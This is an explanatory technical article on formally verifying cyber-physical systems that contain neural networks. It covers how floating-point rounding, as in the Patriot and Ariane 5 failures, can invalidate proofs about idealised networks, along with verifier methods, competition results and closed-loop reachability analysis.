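# Formal verification of cyber-physical systems with learned components: guarantees about the implementation

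## From a safety requirement to a running controller

A cyber-physical system is a physical process together with the computers that sense and steer it. Examples include cars with automatic braking, aircraft, insulin pumps and networked heating valves. Formal verification means proving mathematically that such a system meets a requirement, for instance that a car never hits the vehicle in front. The specification is that requirement written in precise logical form.

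Neural networks have made this harder. A neural network is a function learned from data rather than written by a programmer, and engineers now use them in control software. Most published proofs about these networks assume exact real numbers, but the network in the device uses rounded numbers and runs as compiled code on a chip that has to finish on time.

### The control loop

Control engineers call the physical process being controlled the plant. For a car, the plant is the motion of the car and the traffic around it. Engineers usually model the plant with differential equations for continuous change or difference equations for change in steps. A sensor measures part of the plant's state, such as the distance to the car ahead. The controller is a program that reads the measurement and chooses an action, which an actuator, such as a brake or a motor, carries out. One round of sensing, deciding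 and acting is a control cycle, and a typical controller repeats it many times a second. Each action changes the plant's state, which affects the next measurement, so the plant and controller together form a closed loop.

A neural network can enter this loop as a perception component, which turns a camera image into an estimate such as the position of a pedestrian, or as the controller itself. The standard example of the second is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, which *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes as the field's oldest benchmark. Its network takes five measurements relating the aircraft to an intruder (distance, angles, speeds) and outputs one of five advisories: a strong or weak turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict". Such a network is a stack of layers. Each unit multiplies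 its inputs by learned weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. One common choice, the ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero.

A test checks whether the advisory is right for one input. Five 32-bit inputs allow 2^160 combinations, far more than any test campaign could cover. Tran and Xiang (2020) point out in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* that networks can react wrongly to even slight changes in their inputs, so a correct result for one input is not strong evidence about nearby inputs. A proof covers a whole region of inputs at once. The usual property has the form "for every input x, if P(x) holds then Q(f(x)) holds", where f is the network, P picks out a set of inputs and Q a set of acceptable outputs. For ACAS Xu, one such property is that the network never advises "clear of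 conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and closing. A verifier is a program that either finds an input that breaks the property or establishes that none exists. A sound verifier never declares a property true when it is false of the object analysed.

Unlike testing, which covers few inputs, a proof covers every input. But it applies only to the description the verifier received, whereas a test can be run on the actual device.

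A property of the network's outputs is also weaker than a property of the plant, which is what most people want. Tran and Xiang explain that the specification for a neural control system usually concerns the plant's states, which depend on both the network and the physics. Even if every advisory is reasonable, the aircraft can still end up too close together. Researchers have methods for verifying the network and the physics together. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) cites as a precedent an emergency braking system whose learned controller researchers verified with a model of the car.

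### A robot and a wall

*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) gives a minimal example. A robot drives along a corridor towards a wall. Its distance from the wall is p, its speed is v, and at most T seconds pass between consecutive controller decisions. The requirement is that p never falls below zero. The plant model is a single differential equation, p′ = −v, so the distance shrinks at the robot's speed.

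Once per cycle, the controller picks a speed v ≥ 0. The robot can travel at most Tv metres before the next choice, so the speed is safe if p − Tv ≥ 0. If the robot is p = 0.8 metres from the wall and T = 0.5 seconds, any speed up to 1.6 metres per second is safe.

We can prove by induction that this works forever. Suppose p ≥ 0 when a cycle starts. After t ≤ T seconds, the distance is p − tv ≥ p − Tv ≥ 0. So p ≥ 0 throughout the cycle and at the start of the next one, where the same argument applies. A condition like p ≥ 0 that is true at the start and preserved by every cycle is called an invariant.

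The rule permits a range of speeds. A rule that gives all the actions a controller may take in each state is called a control envelope. Different envelopes can be safe for the same robot. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier version of the example, which ran on commodity robot hardware. Its rule allowed the robot to drive only when its top speed would be safe for a full cycle, and otherwise required a stop. With a top speed of 2 metres per second, the robot has to stop at 0.8 metres under that rule, while the newer rule still allows 1.6 metres per second.

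Suppose a neural network f chooses the speed, so that v = f(p). The requirement on the robot then becomes a requirement on the network: for every p ≥ 0, both f(p) ≥ 0 and p − T·f(p) ≥ 0. If we prove this about f, the two-line argument above shows that the closed loop is safe, though so far both the requirement and the argument are about real numbers.

### The layers between requirement and machine

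Several layers lie between the requirement "the robot never passes the wall" and the controller running on the robot. Each layer specifies details that the layer above left open, and those details can invalidate an argument made at a higher layer.

| Layer | What it adds | In the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Plant model | Equations of motion and limits on what the surroundings can do | Distance falls at exactly the rate v, and speed changes at once |
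| Idealised network | One particular function in place of a range of permitted actions | v = f(p), with exact real arithmetic |
| Number format | A finite set of values, rounding, and a largest number | p, v and every weight become nearby storable values |
| Source code | An order of operations, type conversions, library functions, memory access | A C program that computes f(p) |
| Binary | The compiler's choices, such as merging or rearranging operations | The instructions that the chip executes |
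| Processor | Physical arithmetic units, parallel execution, hardware faults | A flipped bit in a stored weight changes f |
| Timing | A duration for every computation | A late decision lets the robot travel further than Tv |

The plant model assumes that the robot changes speed instantly, which no real robot does. Bohrer and colleagues argue that this simplification is acceptable because their robot drives slowly relative to its braking power. Teuber and colleagues list three ways a real controller differs from its real-valued model: the sensor measures p imprecisely, the computation rounds, and the actuator delivers a speed slightly different from the one commanded.

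Cordeiro and colleagues call the lower part of the table the "implementation gap", meaning the difference between the object a proof is about and the artefact that runs. Verifiers typically read a network from a file in ONNX, an exchange format that lists the layers and weights. The file does not specify how parallel hardware will split the work, which convolution algorithm the runtime will select, or the order of additions, which affects a rounded sum. Standard mathematical functions also round differently from one library to another. Cordeiro and colleagues judge that most publications nevertheless assume, without saying so, that what holds for the file holds for the implementation.

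### Fixed point and floating point

Fixed point is one of the two main ways digital hardware stores numbers. A fixed-point number is an integer with an agreed position for the binary point. With 8 fractional bits, the unit is 1/256, so 0.1 is 25.6 units, which truncates to 25 units, or 0.09765625. The truncation error is always less than one unit, however large the number is. However, a signed 16-bit word with 8 fractional bits only covers −128 to just under 128, and each additional bit moved to the fraction halves that range.

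A floating-point number stores a fixed count of significant digits and an exponent that sets the position of the binary point. In the 32-bit format that the main machine-learning libraries use by default, 0.1 becomes roughly 0.1000000015. The format also covers a very wide range, but the spacing between neighbouring values grows with their size. At 16,777,216 the spacing reaches 2, so adding 1 to that number leaves it unchanged.

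Rounding errors of this size look too small to hurt anyone. Two accidents in conventional software, decades before neural controllers, show how they can.

### Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991 a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which struck a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

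After the radar detected a Scud, the software used the missile's velocity and the time of the last detection to predict the region where the missile would appear next, called the "range gate", and ignored everything outside it. The internal clock stored time as a whole number of tenths of a second. The program converted this count to seconds by multiplying it by 0.1, using 24-bit registers.

The binary expansion of 0.1 is 0.000110011001100…, with the same four digits repeating forever. The University of Toronto's *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors* gives the stored value as 0.00011001100110011001100, which is too low by about 0.000000095 in decimal. Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992) gives the stored constant as 0.1 × (1 − 2^−20), which is the same error, about one part in a million.

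One hundred hours is 360,000 seconds, or 3,600,000 ticks of the clock. Each tick lost 0.1 × 2^−20 seconds, and 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 comes to 0.343 seconds. GAO tabulated how far the gate moved as the hours went by:

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of operation, the target fell outside the gate. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. Its designers had expected the system to be mobile and to operate for only a few hours at one site.

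There is a puzzle in this account, and Skeel noticed it. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both clock readings are low by the same factor then so is their difference. One part in a million of a short interval is nothing. The explanation, according to Skeel, lies in a repair. Programmers adapting the Patriot to fast ballistic missiles had written a more accurate conversion routine, which the program needed in about half a dozen places, and they had not inserted it in all of them. The software therefore subtracted a time converted one way from a time converted the other way, and the whole accumulated third of a second turned up in the result. Someone who had analysed the constant 0.1 by itself, assuming consistent use, would have passed it as harmless. (Rounding was not the Patriot's only trouble, either. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether its missiles could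 hit Scuds at all.)

### Ariane 5, 1996

The first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence on 4 June 1996. The cause was a value outside the range of its number format, rather than a lack of precision. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) puts the loss at 370 million dollars.

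The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reconstructs how the rocket was lost. Two identical units measured the rocket's attitude and motion, one active and one on standby. Their software converted a 64-bit floating-point value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit signed integer, and the value exceeded that type's maximum of 32,767. The conversion raised an error that no code handled, and the active unit shut its processor down, as its specification required for any such error. The standby unit, running the same software, had done the same a fraction of a second earlier. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which interpreted it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened. The airflow then tore the rocket apart.

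Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, where the conversion was safe because that rocket's early trajectory could not produce so large a value. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The routine containing the conversion served no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of an Ariane 4 requirement.

An earlier analysis had found seven variables at risk of overflow, and the developers protected four. They left the other three unprotected to keep the processor's load under 80 per cent, reasoning that those values were physically limited or had a large margin. Nobody checked this reasoning against the Ariane 5 trajectory, because the project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory data out of the unit's specification. The closed-loop tests of the complete flight used a software model instead of the real unit. The Inquiry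 Board concluded that using the real unit could have exposed the fault.

Both accidents had causes beyond arithmetic. The Board attributed the Ariane failure to specification and design errors, and the Patriot's rounding became dangerous because of an incomplete patch and a usage pattern that nobody had planned for. But in both cases a false assumption about the world led to failure through the arithmetic, and a description of the system in real numbers would not have shown the problem.

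### Which claims survive in the artefact?

A compact way to state the problem comes from Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*. They separate an abstract guarantee Ĝ, which holds of a model m and its design-time artefacts x (a trained network, for instance), from an operational guarantee G, which holds of a real system w in its environment e. Assumptions A connect the two:

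(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) and (w, e, m, x ⊨ A) together imply (w, e ⊨ G).

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". If the assumptions A fail, the theorem about the model remains true but guarantees nothing about the machine. For Ariane, A included a bound on horizontal velocity that the new rocket exceeded. For the robot, A includes that the program computes f(p) exactly and delivers it within T seconds. Practically no network on a digital computer computes f(p) exactly, and the error matters most where f leaves no spare distance, because the slightest excess speed there carries the robot into the wall.

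The central question is which claims about the model also hold for the implementation, and what is needed to show that they do. The literature is often vague about the assumptions that connect the two. Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024. Safety was the most common guarantee, but the papers rarely stated their assumptions about neural components explicitly. The survey excluded work on real-time scheduling, so it does not show how carefully researchers treat deadlines.

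### Small connected devices

The gap affects small networked devices most, partly because of their arithmetic. Low-precision fixed point suits cheap chips because it needs only integer operations and shifts, but Teuber and colleagues note that it brings larger numerical errors. Designers commonly reduce a network's numbers to 8-bit integers, and some allow each number only three possible values, or two. If the robot stored its distance in a signed 8-bit word with 4 fractional bits, it could record distances only up to 7.9375 metres, in steps of 6.25 centimetres.

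A controller inside a pump or a valve usually has no crew to notice when something drifts. The Patriot had a crew on site, and restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds, reset its clock and removed the error. The crew could have done this had anyone told them how many hours were too many, but the Army's warning of 21 February referred only to "very long run times".

Repairs are slow as well. The Army released corrected Patriot software on 16 February 1991, but it reached Dhahran on the 26th, one day after the attack. Installing each update meant shutting a battery down for an hour or two. The owner of ten thousand sensors along a pipeline faces the same problem without technicians on site, and some devices have no update channel. Manino and colleagues therefore name cyber-physical systems and the Internet of Things as applications where a proof about an idealised network is not acceptable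 on its own.

A safety filter placed after the network to override dangerous actions can make up for some of this, but it has to run on the same hardware and use the same sensors. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), a survey of learned models on edge devices, cautions that control barrier functions, a popular family of these filters, provide guarantees only as reliable as the state estimate and model assumptions behind them.

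## Proofs about a trained network, and what rounding does to them

The safety of the robot driving towards a wall depended on whether its network f met a condition at every distance p ≥ 0. Most verifiers prove such conditions for the idealised network, meaning the trained function computed in exact real numbers.

A network with two inputs is enough to show how they work. Let a and b each lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and let the output be

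y = ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a − b).

The property to prove is y ≥ 0, which a person can check by hand. If a ≥ b, the output is (a + b) − (a − b) = 2b. If a < b, the second term is zero and the output is a + b. So y ranges from 0 to 2. A verifier needs a mechanical procedure for proving this that also works for networks with thousands of units.

### Intervals and straight lines

Interval propagation takes the least computation of these procedures. It carries a lowest and a highest possible value through the network, one operation at a time. Here a + b lies in [0, 2] and a − b lies in [−1, 1]. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the two units lie in [0, 2] and [0, 1]. Subtracting the second interval from the first gives [0 − 1, 2 − 0] = [−1, 2] as the range for y.

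That interval contains the true range, but its lower end is too low. y cannot equal −1, because the first unit would have to be 0, which happens only at a = b = 0, and the second would have to be 1, which happens only at a = 1 and b = 0. Interval propagation does not account for the two units sharing their inputs. The excess width builds up from layer to layer, and in a deep network the final interval is often too wide to prove anything, so the verifier returns "unknown". Researchers call such a method incomplete because it fails to prove some true properties, although it never proves a false one.

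Linear bound propagation keeps more of the information. For each unit it stores two linear functions of the inputs, one that never exceeds the unit's value and one that never falls below it. In the example a + b is never negative, so ReLU(a + b) is simply a + b. The other unit is harder, because a − b can have either sign. Between −1 and 1 the graph of ReLU bends at zero, and it stays on or below the straight line that joins its two end points. That gives ReLU(a − b) ≤ (a − b + 1)/2, and therefore

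y ≥ (a + b) − (a − b + 1)/2 = (a + 3b − 1)/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at a = b = 0, where it equals −0.5. This bound is twice as good as the interval bound, but it still doesn't prove the property.

The line underneath ReLU can have any slope from 0 to 1 and still be valid. The verifier α,β-CROWN tunes these slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the final bound, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Other tools replace the pair of lines with geometric shapes such as zonotopes or star sets, which also record how units depend on one another.

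### Splitting into cases

The bound of −0.5 is loose because the verifier has not determined the sign of one unit's input, a − b. Branch and bound splits the problem at that unit and recomputes the bound for each part. Where a − b ≥ 0, the unit equals a − b and y = 2b. Where a − b ≤ 0, the unit is 0 and y = a + b. Both expressions are at least 0, so the property holds over the whole region.

A verifier can also split the inputs, cutting the square of possible (a, b) pairs into smaller squares. This works well for networks with few inputs, but it fails here because the true minimum is exactly the limit that the specification allows. On a square of side h in the corner at a = b = 0, the linear bound is −h/2, which gets closer to zero as h shrinks but never reaches it.

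Solver-based methods hand the case distinction to a general search program. One common form is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a set of linear inequalities in which some variables may only be 0 or 1. Write r for ReLU(a − b) and add a switch d that is 0 or 1:

r ≥ 0, r ≥ a − b, r ≤ a − b + (1 − d), r ≤ d.

With d = 1 the inequalities force r = a − b, and with d = 0 they force r = 0. The solver then finds that the smallest value of a + b − r is 0. The problem can also be written in another form, satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), in which the solver checks whether any a and b give y < 0. The verifier NeuralSAT uses a technique from SMT solvers. When it finds that a combination of on and off units is impossible, it records the conflict and skips every later case that contains that combination.

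Solvers and branch and bound on the units are both complete in theory, meaning that given enough time they either prove a property of a ReLU network or find an input that breaks it. But the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network allow up to 2^300 on-off patterns, and the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Good bounds make the search feasible by fixing the sign of many units in advance and letting the verifier discard whole branches.

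### What the verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, runs tools on shared networks and properties, with a time limit for each problem. In 2025, 8 teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A year later, 13 tools competed, and the regular track had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of those problems (94 per cent), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months by directing an AI coding agent, came second with 3,108.

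The score hides a wide spread:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Cersyve, safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 of 12 |
| Collins RUL, remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 of 62 |
| CIFAR-100, image classification | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |

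The ACAS Xu properties originally took between seconds and days to verify, and some runs never finished. In a 2026 competition, three tools settled all of them within a limit of 116 seconds each. The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of its properties let only a single pixel vary.

Even networks trained to be easy to verify can be difficult, and size is not the only reason. On a benchmark built from six such image classifiers, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 properties with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The competition version contains 60 of these properties, deliberately weighted towards the slow ones, and the winner solved 38. By contrast, an intentionally simple tool that searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds, without branching, solved 46 per cent of the regular track. Proofs about the idealised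 network have become routine for the small networks that a pump or a drone would use as a controller.

A tool that reports a violation must supply the input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input. A reported proof comes with no such evidence and counts as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, in which case the tool that reported the proof loses 150 points instead of earning 10. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a longer-term goal.

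Even running the network on a counterexample raises the question of which arithmetic to use.

### Addition that depends on order

In real numbers, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is 1. In single precision, the 32-bit floating-point format, the result is 0, because storable values just above 2^24 are 2 apart and 2^24 + 1 is rounded back to 2^24. In double precision, the 64-bit format, the values are much closer together and the result is 1. Single precision also gives 1 if the machine subtracts 2^24 before adding 1.

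Floating-point addition is not associative, so a sum depends on the order of its terms. One unit in a neural network may add hundreds or thousands of products, and the ONNX file does not specify the order.

Rounding can break some properties of the two-input network but not others. The property y ≥ 0 holds on any device that rounds each step to the nearest value, because b is not negative, so a + b is at least a − b, and rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. A slightly stronger property, that y > 0 whenever b > 0, is true in real numbers, because y is then either 2b or a + b, but it can fail on the device. If a = 1 and b = 2^−26, which is about 0.000000015, both a + b and a − b round to 1 in single precision, and the device computes y = 0. A complete verifier working in exact arithmetic would therefore prove a property that the device violates.

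The organisers of VNN-COMP faced the same problem with counterexamples. A counterexample that narrowly violates a property in one program may satisfy it in another. Earlier editions accepted violations within a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. Since 2026 the organisers have run every submitted input in one fixed version of one runtime, on a CPU. The input must meet the specification's input constraints exactly. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the result cannot invalidate another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that this runtime is only one finite-precision implementation, and that the verdict in borderline cases depends on which implementation is chosen.

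### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two kinds of soundness for verifiers. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the network's exact real-valued output, even though the verifier computes with rounded numbers. It is practically sound if its bounds always contain the deployed network's output, which is computed in floating point and in an environment that may vary from run to run. They argue that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness, and that practical soundness requires considerably more computation.

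Interval analysis achieves practical soundness, the positive half of their result, if the verifier uses the device's number format, performs the device's operations in the same order, and rounds every lower end down and every upper end up. Rounding preserves order, so if the device's intermediate values lie inside the intervals before an operation, they also lie inside them afterwards. Repeating this step extends the guarantee through the whole network.

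The guarantee no longer holds, however, when the verifier and the device perform the operations in different orders. In the sum above, a verifier that subtracts first gets exactly 0 and then exactly 1, so its interval is [1, 1]. This interval is correct for the real-valued result, and the verifier is theoretically sound, but a device that adds first outputs 0, which is outside the interval. If the verifier also added first, it would bound 2^24 + 1 between 2^24 and 2^24 + 2 and get [0, 2], which contains the device's output. Extra precision does not help, because in double precision the verifier gets [1, 1] in either order, which still excludes 0.

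If the order of additions is unknown, or a scheduler changes it between runs, the verifier has to cover every order that could occur. There are 3 ways to add three numbers in pairs and more than 34 million ways to add ten. A first-layer unit that reads an image of 28 by 28 pixels adds 784 products, which can be done in far more ways still.

Szász and colleagues tested their argument on several well-known verifiers, using networks they had prepared to behave differently in different environments, and no verifier passed every test. One of these networks classified images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It labelled 98.11 per cent of the test images correctly in one environment and 0.11 per cent in another, with the same weights. Random guessing would give about 10 per cent, so the errors were not random.

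Many of the leading tools do not attempt even theoretical soundness in the strict sense. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, CORA and NNV among the verifiers that assume real arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations. PyRAT, which placed third in the 2026 competition, rounds its intervals outwards, and its developers state that it is sound under floating point on a CPU. As the sum above shows, outward rounding accounts for rounding error in the verifier's own calculation, but whether it also covers rounding error on the device depends on the order in which the device performs the operations.

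### Networks that nobody tampered with

A specially constructed network is enough to prove that a verifier can be wrong, which matters to anyone who accepts a network from a supplier together with a certificate. It is weaker evidence about networks trained in the ordinary way. For those, the evidence starts with *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020).

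Jia and Rinard left the networks unchanged and searched for inputs on which rounding errors would invalidate a proof of robustness. A network is robust at a given image if no image within a small distance of it receives a different label. The networks classified MNIST digits and small colour photographs, and the verifier was MIPVerify, a complete MILP tool. Jia and Rinard darkened an image until the verifier only just accepted it as robust, so that a further change in brightness of about one part in ten million would reverse the verifier's answer. They then took the nearby image that came closest to receiving a different label and changed its pixels at random by about 0.0000002. For some of these changes, rounding errors made the network give the image a different label, which the verifier had ruled out.

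Such an image is specific to one implementation, so it may not break the proof on another device. Jia and Rinard compared five ways of computing the same convolution layer, two on a CPU and three on a GPU, and most of them produced different errors. Winograd convolution, a fast method, had larger errors than the direct methods.

Murray tested whether rounding in ordinary networks can make certificates false. The tests used a certifier by Tobler, Syeda and Murray that is formally verified and calculates in exact fractions, so rounding occurs only in the network. When inputs could be chosen freely, Murray found false certificates for all three ordinarily trained image classifiers, but only at distances between 0.00000004 and 0.000002. Users of these models usually ask about distances from 0.141 to 0.3. At those distances, a search starting from every certified test image found no false certificates.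 The search was not exhaustive, so this is good evidence but not proof that none exist.

In 16-bit floating point, false certificates appeared at distances from 0.0004 to 0.009. These distances are thousands of times larger than in single precision, and within a factor of about 30 of those ordinarily used.

Murray then repeated the search on versions of the three networks with weights altered to make rounding errors about a million times larger. Accuracy hardly changed, with the digit classifier getting 98.33 per cent of the test images right, compared with 98.40 before. The certifier still accepted 9,549 of 10,000 images at the standard distance, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. For the other two models, the search refuted 204 and 370 certificates, or 2.5 and 7.9 per cent. A real-arithmetic analysis cannot distinguish the altered networks from the originals, because the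 quantities it examines are nearly the same in both.

Ignoring rounding is therefore usually harmless for an ordinary single-precision image classifier, because the errors are small compared with most images' distance from any decision boundary. The same may not be true of a controller, because its specification covers a whole region of states, and the worst state in that region may have no slack. For example, the robot at p = 0 is safe only if its speed is exactly zero. Optimisation tends to push a controller towards such limits because performance is best there.

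### Certificates with a rounding term

One solution is to calculate how large the rounding error can get and require that much extra slack. Murray does this for certificates based on a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that moving a function's input by a distance ε moves its output by at most L·ε.

Let m be the margin, the score of the winning class minus the score of a rival. In real arithmetic, every image within distance ε of the image x gets the same label as x if m > L·ε for every rival. L depends only on the weights, so the certifier computes it once per network, and each check then takes milliseconds.

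A rounded network has no Lipschitz constant, since its output can jump by a fixed amount between two inputs that are almost identical. Murray therefore keeps the constant of the idealised network and makes a detour through real arithmetic. Suppose the device computes the margin m̂ at x. The real-valued margin at x is lower by at most an error E₁. Moving to another input x′ in the ball lowers the real-valued margin by at most L·ε. Going back to the device's arithmetic at x′ costs at most a second error E₂. So the label is safe on the device if

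m̂ − L·ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0.

The two errors come from a standard analysis of rounded sums. In single precision, one operation has a relative error of at most u = 2^−24. For a sum of n products, the relative error, measured against the sum of the products' absolute values, is at most (1 + u)^n − 1. This bound is close to n·u when n·u is small, and it is about 0.00005 for 784 inputs. At each layer of the network, the certifier multiplies the accumulated error by the most that layer can stretch a vector, then adds the layer's own new error. It also checks that no value can exceed the largest number in the format.

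The bound on a sum holds for every order of addition, so it covers the case where interval analysis gives no guarantee, without the need to list the orders. This makes the bound conservative, because it allows for the worst rounding error at every step.

How much it pays depends on the task. The table gives the share of test inputs that Murray's method certified in single precision:

| Task | Real arithmetic (%) | With rounding term (%) | With measurements (%) |
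|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST, clothing images | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10, colour photographs | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS, particle-physics data | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes of characters | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes of characters | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

The last column uses a double-precision run of the network, which a developer can do before release. Comparing it with a run at the deployed precision gives the rounding error at x, up to a tiny remainder that the theory bounds. The sizes of the intermediate values tighten the estimate for the rest of the ball.

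CIFAR-10 is the expensive case. There the rounding term is on average 1.09 times as large as L·ε. For the 62-class character network, whose hidden layers are the same, the ratio is 0.08. The photographs have more pixels, so the numbers entering the network are larger overall, and the radius is smaller, which leaves less room to hide an error in. (Attacks also showed that at least a third of the CIFAR-10 test images are not robust at that radius to begin with.)

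The method rejected every false certificate the earlier searches had found, and it certified nothing on the altered networks at the standard distances. Each check took 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop.

Murray also compared it with ERAN, which he believes is the only other public verifier for networks of this size that accounts for floating-point execution. ERAN adds a rounding allowance to every product, and the allowances compound. In its standard single-precision mode, it verified almost nothing on four of the five image models. Even when Murray used a more lenient version that deliberately undercounts the rounding, the share of CIFAR-10 images that ERAN verified and the network classified correctly fell from 41.26 to 3.00 per cent. The comparison is inexact because ERAN's region of allowed changes has a different shape and lies inside Murray's, which if anything makes verification easier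 for ERAN.

The theorems behind the certificate are machine-checked, but the program that applies them is ordinary Python, which Murray validated by testing and audit. The theory assumes that each operation rounds to the nearest value and that very small results keep a reduced precision instead of becoming zero. TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, breaks the second assumption in single precision. Murray extends the theory to that case on paper, but it still doesn't cover fused operations or hardware-specific routines. The experiments used only fully connected ReLU networks, and the method certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic.

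Adding a rounding term to the proof also requires slack in the specification. If the specification leaves the robot no slack at p = 0, subtracting any error, however small, makes the proof fail, and the designer has to change the requirement so that the robot stops a little short of the wall.

### Solvers that model rounding, and a fixed order

A MILP verifier can model the rounding too. FMIPVerify, which Yang, Chen and colleagues published in 2024, replaces the network's floating-point operations with real intervals that contain their results, and the solver then searches as before. Murray reports that its evaluation used digit and clothing images shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels and networks about a tenth the size of his own.

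The solver also makes rounding errors. MIPVerify's solver works in double precision, and Jia and Rinard note that exact or safely rounded solvers exist but perform poorly. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot propose a different kind of solver to close this gap between sound theory and floating-point code. Software verifiers, as used by Manino and colleagues, instead analyse the network's C code, so they also check the order of operations.

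The remaining reply is to change the device instead of the proof. If every run adds the same numbers in the same order, interval analysis that follows that order is practically sound. Fixing the order is slow and laborious on large parallel machines. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check neural network results computed on someone else's hardware, describes libraries that force reproducible results and training systems that log rounding decisions so that another GPU can replay them. It reports that both substantially reduce speed and require substantial engineering work. *TAO*'s own method does not require identical results and accepts any output within a tolerance calculated for each operation. Where the order of additions is undocumented, a measurement tool called FPRev can reconstruct it from the outputs of the hardware and software in use.

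The order of additions is easier to predict on small devices. A controller with a single processor core and no parallel scheduler always adds in the order the compiled program gives, so a verifier can copy that order if it examines the program after the compiler has finished rearranging it. Jia and Rinard suggest using quantised networks, which compute with integers. Integer addition gives the same sum in any order as long as nothing overflows, but the designer then has to choose a format whose coarser rounding the system can tolerate.

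## Proving the network and the physical system safe together

Suppose a verifier proves that the robot's network never commands more than 1 metre per second when the wall is less than a metre away. The robot can satisfy this property and still hit the wall if it drives at 1 metre per second from 0.3 metres away and half a second passes between decisions. The speed chosen in one cycle determines the distance the network receives in the next, so a safety proof has to cover the whole sequence of cycles.

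Reachability analysis computes where the robot can be after one cycle, then after two, and so on. The alternative is to find an invariant, which covers any number of cycles at once. A small network is enough to compare them:

f(p) = ReLU(p) − ReLU(p − 2).

Within 2 metres of the wall, the commanded speed in metres per second equals the distance to the wall in metres. Further away, the commanded speed stays at 2 metres per second. The robot makes a decision every T = 0.5 seconds.

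### Following a set of states forward

Reachability analysis starts from a set of states, here 0.8 ≤ p ≤ 1. It bounds the network's output over that set, using the same methods that verifiers use for a network alone, and gets 0.8 ≤ v ≤ 1. It then applies the plant equation to both sets. Half a second later the distance is p − 0.5v, which interval arithmetic places between 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The next cycle starts from that range.

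| Cycles completed | True range of p (metres) | Computed range of p (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.1 to 0.125 | −0.225 to 0.45 |

After three cycles the analysis can no longer rule out a collision, although the robot is at least 10 centimetres from the wall. The intervals don't capture how speed depends on distance, so they include a robot 0.8 metres away driving at the speed meant for 1 metre. Each cycle widens the computed range by 50%, and the next cycle starts from that wider range.

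Better tools record how the speed depends on the distance. If the tool records that v = p, then p − 0.5v is 0.5p and the ranges are exact. For a larger network, the recorded relation is only approximate. Suppose it guarantees only that v is within 0.05 of p. The lower bound on the distance then falls from 0.8 to 0.375, 0.163, 0.056 and 0.003, and it becomes negative in the fifth cycle, two cycles later than without the recorded relation.

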